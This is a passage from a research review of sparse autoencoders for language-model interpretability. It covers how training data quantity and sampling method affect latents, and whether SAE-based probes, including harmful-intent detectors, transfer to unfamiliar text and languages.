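| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Every row is still rising at 50 million activations. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that is about 3,000 activations per latent, well above the roughly 1,200 at which reconstruction levelled off in Koriagin and colleagues' tests. Studying individual latents therefore requires more data than achieving low reconstruction error.

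Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser measure, which has no similarity threshold and requires only that a latent's encoder and decoder be matched to the same partner. By that measure, 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents already had a counterpart at 5 million. They infer that the small SAEs first learn recognisable versions of the reference latents and refine them later. Their own examples make this doubtful. In one pair, the 5-million latent fired on the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner fired on mathematical formatting.

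### Less data or less training?

The paper reports that the SAEs used each selected activation once and that the number of optimisation steps was the same for every budget. These claims are hard to reconcile because, with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. The small runs either had far fewer steps, repeated their activations, or drew on much more text than the budgets imply.

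The L0 values suggest that the run on 5 million activations lasted more than 2,400 steps, or that the warm-up was shorter than the paper describes. According to the paper, the sparsity penalty rose to full strength over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would have ended with about half the intended penalty. On Gemma, the narrower ReLU SAE with the strongest penalty had an L0 of 84 at 500 million activations, and the one with half that penalty had an L0 of 271. At 5 million activations, the strongest-penalty SAE had an L0 of 83, so it almost certainly trained under the full penalty.

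The difference matters a great deal for reading the table of matches. If the 5-million SAEs had a hundredth of the updates, their 2% match rate reflects short training as much as scarce data, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training alone increases the overlap between SAEs. Koriagin and colleagues' fitted law gives a rough idea of the size of the effect on reconstruction:

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

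D is the number of latents in thousands, and N_eff is the effective number of activations in millions, after discounting repeats. For 32,000 latents, training on 5 million activations repeated 100 times lowers explained variance by about 0.03 compared with training on 500 million fresh ones. Using the 5 million only once would lower it by about 0.18, though this figure is an extrapolation well below the range of the fit.

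The match rates also lack a ceiling, because Ghosh and colleagues report no second 500-million SAE with another seed to show how many latents two full-sized runs would share. For the Gemma BatchTopK, a 29% match at 50 million would mean that the data was nearly sufficient if two full-sized runs shared 35% of their latents, but far from sufficient if they shared 70%.

The SAEs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With independent starting weights and at least 16,384 latents, that would almost never happen. Shared starting weights inflate the match rate, and a latent that never fires in either run could even count as a perfect match. This may explain part of the ReLU SAEs' high match rates at 5 million, but it can't easily explain the rise from 2% to 29%,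 because further training moves latents away from their starting weights.

### Two ways to choose activations

With random sampling, every activation in the buffer has the same chance of selection. A concept found on one token in 10,000 keeps that frequency, on average, however small the sample. Farthest-point sampling instead tries to cover the space evenly:

1. Pick one activation at random.
2. For each activation not yet picked, measure the distance to the nearest one already picked.
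3. Pick the activation for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough.

Farthest-point sampling is common outside interpretability. *Gradient-Guided Furthest Point Sampling for Robust Training Set Selection* (2025) builds on it to choose molecules for training data. *RadiusFPS* (2026) compares it with random sampling on a 3D scan of a dragon figurine. Random sampling leaves clumps and gaps, while farthest-point sampling gives evenly spaced points.

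Suppose we want to pick three of eight two-dimensional activations. Six lie close together, at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), (3,1) and (3,2), and two are outliers, at (9,1) and (2,9). If farthest-point sampling starts at (2,1), it next picks (2,9), the farthest activation, at a distance of 8. It then picks (9,1), which is 7 away from the nearest activation already picked, while all the others are within 1.5 of one. The sample contains both outliers and one of the other six activations. Random sampling would pick both outliers only 11% of the time.

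The average length of the eight activations is 4.2, and the average length of the three picked is 6.8. This is no accident of the example. The squared distance between two activations is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y

so, unless the two point in similar directions, a longer activation is farther from the others. Farthest-point sampling therefore favours long activations even when their directions are no more varied than those of short ones. It can also miss rare concepts. If a rare concept adds a component of length 1 to an otherwise ordinary activation of length 50, the activation barely moves and the rule has little reason to pick it.

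### What selecting for distance changed

At equal budgets, farthest-point sampling gave higher automated interpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of the comparisons that Ghosh and colleagues made across models, designs and budgets. Most other scores fell. The table gives the average difference on Gemma, farthest-point minus random:

| Score (higher is better) | ReLU, 5 million | ReLU, 50 million | BatchTopK, 5 million | BatchTopK, 50 million |
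| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated interpretability | +0.006 | +0.010 | +0.026 | +0.025 |
| Loss recovered | −0.020 | −0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 |
| Probing with one latent | −0.016 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.017 |
| Freedom from absorption | −0.011 | −0.054 | −0.010 | −0.126 |
| Spurious correlation removal | −0.064 | −0.037 | −0.090 | −0.084 |

The drop in reconstruction quality is the most reliable of these results, since it appears at every budget for both designs and shrinks as the budget grows. The theory of mixed training data also predicts it. Selecting for distance gives unusual activations more weight in the training loss, so the SAE does worse on the ordinary ones that dominate the test text.

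Spurious correlation removal measures how much deleting a few latents reduces a classifier's reliance on an unwanted cue, such as gender. The drop in this score looks large but deserves little weight, because Chanin found that on artificial data a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Each BatchTopK average also covers only four settings, so some of the differences in those columns could be due to chance.

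That leaves interpretability as the main argument for selecting varied activations. But the selected activations were also longer than average. On Gemma, their average length was 29% above that of the full stream at 5 million activations, 23% at 25 million and 19% at 50 million. The increases were 16% to 34% on Qwen and 12% to 24% on Pythia. Random samples matched the stream almost exactly. An activation that is 29% longer adds about 66% more squared error for the same relative error, so training gives the most weight to whatever makes activations long. If long activations tend to express a few concepts strongly, their latents could be easier to describe even if the data isn't more diverse in any useful sense.

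The average direction also moved, by about 20 degrees on Gemma at the smallest budget, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of direction. A fairer test would scale all activations to the same length before measuring distances, or compare the selected activations with a random sample that has the same lengths, but Ghosh and colleagues report neither.

Sparsity is another rival explanation, and it accounts for nearly all of the gain in BatchTopK SAEs. The SAEs trained on selected activations used far fewer latents on test text. Farthest-point sampling gave an L0 of 51 to 58 in the narrower Gemma SAEs, compared with about 80 for random sampling. The cause is probably the firing threshold, which BatchTopK SAEs estimate during training and then keep fixed. Training activations with larger norms produce larger latent values and a higher threshold, which fewer latents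 reach on ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often improves interpretability scores, and Ghosh and colleagues' results show by how much. With random sampling, 16,384 latents and 50 million activations, the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma scored 0.778 at an L0 of 160 and 0.835 at an L0 of 80. Farthest-point sampling produced an SAE with an L0 of 116 and a score of 0.811. A straight line between the two random-sampling results gives 0.809 at that L0, so lowering L0 with random sampling would give about the same gain.

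This doesn't work for every design. For the Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, halving L0 under random sampling raised the score by only 0.006, while farthest-point sampling raised it by 0.052 at the lower L0 setting. Either the variety or the length of the selected activations does seem to help there.

### Sharing a budget among corpora

All of this text came from FineWeb. The experiment varied how spread out the activations were, but not the number or kind of sources. Adding chat or code brings in concepts missing from the web pages, which no selection rule can supply, so a poor result for farthest-point sampling is not evidence against mixing corpora.

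The results on quantity are more useful for planning a mix. Suppose a researcher has a budget of 500 million activations for an SAE with 32,000 latents and moves 50 million of them from web text to chat. Under Koriagin and colleagues' law, the reduction in web data lowers explained variance on web text by only about 0.001. Moving half the budget lowers it by about 0.009. These figures assume that web text keeps the whole dictionary. Chat would also take up some of the latents, which probably reduces explained variance on web text more than the loss of data does. At budgets of this size, the shares therefore matter mainly because they determine which concepts get a latent, and much less because one corpus has too few tokens.

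A small amount of data harms reconstruction less than it harms the reliability of individual latents. A chat corpus with a 10% share supplies 50 million activations, and at that budget most latents in Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs had no strict match in the reference. A researcher who wants to study particular chat latents should therefore train a second SAE with another seed before trusting them. A small share affects rare concepts most. A concept that appears on 1 in 100,000 chat tokens would occur about 500 times in those 50 million activations, and about 50 times if the researcher kept only 5 million of them. For comparison, the average latent in a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80 fires about 24,000 times in one pass through 5 million activations.

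Farthest-point sampling seems like a bad way to divide a budget between sources. Applied to a pooled buffer, it would give a larger share to whichever corpus has activations with larger norms. A mix intended to be 50% chat could become 70% chat for reasons unrelated to what the SAE is meant to study. Choosing the shares by hand and sampling at random within each corpus avoids this. Researchers who still want geometric variety could use farthest-point sampling within each corpus, after scaling the activations to a common norm.

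There is little research on gentler alternatives. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a reweighted SAE and reports that it reconstructs the true features of artificial data better when those features are not very sparse. The tests varied feature sparsity but not the mix of texts. Muhamed and colleagues' tilted loss comes closer to solving the problem of rare concepts, but makes latents less specific. No one seems to have published a test of removing duplicate activations, such as those from an instruction that opens every chat. Removing exact copies would free part of the budget without favouring long activations, and would require only a check for identical openings in the text, with no distance calculations.

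## Do the features hold up on unfamiliar text and tasks?

A latent that reappears in every SAE researchers train can still fail as a detector on new text. To test for this, researchers use one labelled dataset to choose latents or train a probe on them, then score the result on other datasets. For example, they might find the latents that best separate harmful from harmless requests in one dataset and check whether those latents also work on another.

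The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Researchers compare a sparse probe, which uses a few latents, with a dense probe, which uses every number in the original activation.

These tests involve three sets of text, and changing each answers a different question:

- Changing only the test data shows how well an existing detector transfers.
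- Changing only the probe's training data shows whether other labelled examples would pick out better latents.
- Changing only the SAE's training text shows whether a different mix would produce latents that transfer better.

Papers describe all three as distribution shift. But testing whether diverse text gives more robust features requires varying the SAE's training text, which most of the studies below did not do.

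Many researchers expected sparse probes to transfer well, because a probe with few latents has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) proved a theorem that supports this intuition, provided the training and test data overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the classifier uses. The data can differ in every other way. A latent that fires on the training data but not on the test data breaks this condition.

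### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other collections and also included new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless requests look harmful.

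The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Finetuning the SAE on chat text closed about half the gap between the sparse and dense probes. The labelled data stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the SAE's training text affects transfer. But the chat text was also closer in format to the test prompts, so the result supports training on text that resembles the task, though not necessarily on diverse text.

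Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions to see how much relevant information the SAE discarded. On familiar prompts, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the finetuned one. If these are differences in AUC, the probe would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time with the original SAE and 4% with the finetuned one, compared with 0.1% for a probe on the original activations. Finetuning closed only about a fifth of the gap on unfamiliar prompts, so the chat text may have helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer latents.

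The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the dense probe scored 0.999 and an SAE could at best tie. The team had also used SAE latents to clean the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a latent that fired on question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes. After the team fixed this and other formatting differences, the dense probe could no longer rely on them either.

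Smith and colleagues give four possible reasons for the failure, and better training text would help with only some of them:

- The model may have no simple representation of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to detect it. No SAE corpus can change this.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly, as with absorption. More suitable text might help, but it could also make absorption worse.
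- Some relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary. This is where extra text should help most.
- The SAE may represent misleading cues as clearly as relevant ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones. A more diverse corpus could even add latents for more such cues.

The team suspects a mixture of these. It moved most of its effort away from fundamental research on SAEs, partly because of this result and partly because of other groups' negative results.

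### Answerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether latents could detect that a question has an answer. This is a harder test of transfer than changing the wording of a prompt, because questions can be unanswerable for different reasons. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2. They picked the latents that best predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, and tested them on four other datasets. The table shows the results at layer 31.

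| Dataset | Why a question has no answer | Test examples | Best latents from SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | The passage lacks the information | 1,800 | About 80% accuracy |
| IDK | A short passage lacks the requested detail | 484 | A few matched the dense probe |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question comes with the wrong passage | 2,000 | Poor |
| Equations | A variable has no value | 2,000 | Several did very well |
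| Celebrities | The question asks the age of an invented person | 600 | A few did well |

Dense probes reached about 90% on SQuAD but didn't transfer reliably either. They did badly on the celebrity questions, and their scores on unfamiliar datasets varied a lot depending on which random sample of SQuAD data they were trained on. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on other datasets.

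Heindrich and colleagues searched for latents on each dataset separately and always found one with over 80% accuracy. Luck can't explain this, because even on the smallest dataset the best of 131,000 random guessers would get only about 60%. So the SAE contained good latents for every dataset, but selecting on SQuAD missed some of them.

The SAE may still have lacked a general latent for answerability. The best latent for the celebrity questions might recognise famous names, and the best one for equations might detect undefined variables. Each would predict the labels in its own dataset, but the two would represent different concepts.

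Heindrich and colleagues didn't vary the SAE's training text. They note that an SAE's features depend heavily on that text, but their results suggest looking first at the labelled data. If a good latent already exists and the search misses it, retraining the SAE on a broader corpus won't necessarily help the search succeed. Choosing latents that work on several labelled datasets at once might help, but they didn't try this.

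In one experiment, training the probe on BoolQ instead of the same number of SQuAD examples made transfer considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all paired with mismatched passages, so a latent that detects mismatches can look like one that detects answerability. The same SAE can therefore seem much more or less robust depending on which examples researchers use to search it for latents.

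The main results use each latent's value before the activation function, so a latent can contribute even when it would normally be zero. This makes the results harder to apply to ordinary SAE use. Measuring after the activation function left fewer usable latents but didn't change the overall findings.

### A living room in French

The broadest comparison is Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 classification datasets. Most of the experiments concerned small datasets, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and adding SAE probes to the available methods gave no average improvement in any of these conditions. For the experiment on unfamiliar text, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight datasets and tested each on 300 altered examples:

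- For three datasets, which ask whether a phrase such as "living room" appears, they changed the language.
- For three datasets about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters.
- For grammar and logical entailment, they used existing collections of unusually hard examples.

All the sparse probes used one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-9B, with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114. They often transferred worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

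The "living room" dataset shows why. These are four of the eight latents that best separated its classes in English, with their AUC in English and in French:

| What the latent seems to detect | English | French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Living rooms and parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations and times | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

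The technical latent probably picked up an accidental pattern in the English examples, since it fell below chance in French. The living-room latent, by contrast, detects the right concept, but mostly in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

The researchers also checked how much accidental patterns mattered overall. They had a language model rank the eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the less relevant ones. On two datasets, keeping only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the drop caused by the unfamiliar text. With 300 test examples, an AUC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03, so some of that gain could be noise. On a third dataset, about politicians, dropping latents didn't help.

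*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a study of image models, makes a distinction that fits the French result. A latent can correctly ignore unfamiliar examples that lack a concept but detect only some of those that contain it. If the living-room latent never fired on the negative French examples, an AUC of 0.64 would mean that it fired on 28% of the positive ones, and checking only for false alarms would not reveal the misses.

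Gemma Scope's training text was mostly English, so adding French might fix this failure, but only if it produced a latent that fires in both languages. A separate French latent wouldn't help a probe trained on English examples, because it wouldn't fire on them and so would get no useful weight. Separate latents could arise because the sparsity penalty can favour one latent for each combination of concept and language, just as it can favour a merged latent for legal vocabulary and formal tone.

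Kantamneni and colleagues never changed the SAE's training corpus, so they didn't test its effect. An experiment could run the same translation test on two SAEs with the same width, L0 and number of training tokens, one trained on several languages and the other only on English. It should also add French examples to the probe's training data, to distinguish an SAE with no French latent from one whose French latent the English-trained probe can't use.

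### Changing the method instead of the corpus

Some of the problem may come from how SAEs learn. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis before passing the text to the language model. They expected this masking to weaken accidental associations between words so that the SAE would not rely on them. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 500 million tokens of web text, with and without it, and tested them on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight altered datasets.

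At an L0 of 20, masking raised the average AUC by 1.48 points on Pythia-160M and 2.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, on a 100-point scale, though dense probes still did better. The score for avoiding absorption rose by about 2.4 points on Pythia and 3.8 on Gemma, while explained variance was slightly lower on both. The benefits were less consistent at higher L0. On Gemma, absorption was slightly worse with masking at an L0 of 80 or 160. The paper gives no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

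Masking changed the text that the model processed but not the corpus, so the gain in transfer is modest evidence that the contexts in which words appear matter, as well as the choice of documents. The gain also fits the theory that concepts are easier to separate when they sometimes occur apart. That theory explains absorption less convincingly, because "short" always starts with "s", however the text is masked or varied. Masking could reduce absorption in some other way, for example by making the SAE use more latents for differences in context and fewer for individual words.

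In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations of familiar concepts. In their artificial data, each activation is a sum of a few known concept directions. Concept 1 appears only with concepts from one half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the other half during testing. The test reveals whether a classifier for concept 1 has learned to rely on the concepts that appeared with it in training.

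They separated the SAE's dictionary from its encoder to find the cause of the failure. An ordinary encoder computes the latents in one step. FISTA, an older method, takes a dictionary and searches over many steps for a sparse combination of its elements that reconstructs each activation.

With the true concept directions, FISTA gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations did contain the information. With an SAE's learned directions, FISTA usually did little better than the SAE's own encoder. The main problem was therefore the dictionary, because many of its directions were wrong. TopK was an exception on the smaller problems. With 100 concepts, its directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the true ones.

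More training data barely helped the SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well the latents tracked the true concepts, with 1 as a perfect score. As the number of training examples rose from 100 to 100,000, TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and updating the dictionary rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 examples, but its score fell to about 0.3 when the number of concepts reached 10,000.

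This is good evidence that an SAE can still learn the wrong directions when given more of the same data, but it doesn't test diversity, because none of the 100,000 training examples contained the combinations in the test. Replacing a small share of the examples with ones that do would show how much variety could help. The size of the failure may also depend on the artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, the best SAE recovered known features much more accurately.

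On real activations, the classical method beat a TopK SAE on all eight standard probing datasets for Gemma-2-2B, averaging 95.8% accuracy against 94.6%. Dense probes reached 95.6%. The test text came from the same datasets as the probe's training examples, so these results don't show better transfer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

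A third approach adjusts an existing SAE to new text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that unfamiliar text changes which directions carry most of the activation's size, so a dictionary fitted to the old text points partly the wrong way. Let P_old project onto the r strongest directions in the dictionary, and P_new onto the r strongest directions in the new activations. They proved that

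extra squared error ≥ (γ/2) × ‖P_new − P_old‖²

The extra error comes from keeping only the old directions instead of the new ones. The number γ is the gap in average squared activation between the r-th strongest new direction and the next. If γ is large, a large mismatch must therefore add a lot of error. But a wide dictionary usually spans the whole activation space, so the theorem describes its strongest directions and not everything the SAE can reconstruct.

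Their method uses unlabelled activations from the new text to rotate the old decoder towards the new directions and then refit it. It matched or beat full retraining on the new text at identifying latents that affect the model's output, so some of the benefit of a better corpus may be available without training a new SAE. But it leaves the encoder unchanged, so every latent fires as before. A probe on those latents would make the same mistakes, and the living-room latent would still not fire on the French phrase.

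*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens. Its best version classified scientific papers from later years into eight fields with 82.9% accuracy. The Pile contains papers from the same source, so the test papers were newer but not necessarily an unfamiliar kind of text. This change over time is probably milder than a change of language or task.

### What better data could achieve

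Few experiments have both changed the SAE's training text and tested probes on unfamiliar examples. Smith and colleagues did so by adding chat text related to their task. Bricken and colleagues added extra biology text, also related to their task, and their classifiers improved on all but one test set. Cho and colleagues also compared training corpora, but they tested probes on familiar datasets and found almost identical average accuracy.

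The evidence therefore supports adding relevant text more than it supports diversity in general. But in the harmful-intent experiment, half the gap remained after finetuning, even though the new text was well suited to the task. This makes it unlikely that changing the corpus alone will solve the transfer problem. The experiment covered only one task, one model and a short period of finetuning, so the remaining gap could differ for other concepts.

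Kantamneni and colleagues' eight altered datasets would be a practical way to test whether more diverse training text improves transfer. Researchers could train some SAEs on one corpus and others on a mixture, using several seeds for each and keeping everything else the same. Without that comparison, poor transfer from the existing Gemma Scope SAEs doesn't show that diverse text fails to help.

### Is probing the right test?

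Some of these failures may have little bearing on the main use of SAEs. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe starts with a concept that someone has already named and labelled. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that poor results with known concepts shouldn't discourage this exploratory use. For example, a researcher could use latents to find an unexpected bias in a model or a misleading pattern in medical data.

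In the probing studies, the question-mark latent exposed a flaw in Smith and colleagues' data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical sentences that revealed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Both groups also point out that simpler methods can find such problems. Inspecting the text that most strongly activated an ordinary dense probe revealed the same kinds of errors, although existing SAE tools made the search easier.

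A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Subhash and Josh, who led the 113-dataset study, argued that even an ideal SAE might lose to a dense probe. The main experiments used one layer for every task, and a concept that is simple at another layer may be spread over many features at the one used. A sparse probe can't combine hundreds of weak clues as a dense probe can. Someone who replied agreed that this could favour dense probes but expected the effect to be small.

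These objections are persuasive for someone exploring a model without a particular concept in mind, but much weaker for someone who wants a reliable detector of harmful requests, because a dense probe takes less compute and worked better. Exploration also needs some robustness. If a researcher labels a latent "living rooms" after reading only English examples, and it doesn't activate on a French document, they could wrongly conclude that the model isn't representing a living room.
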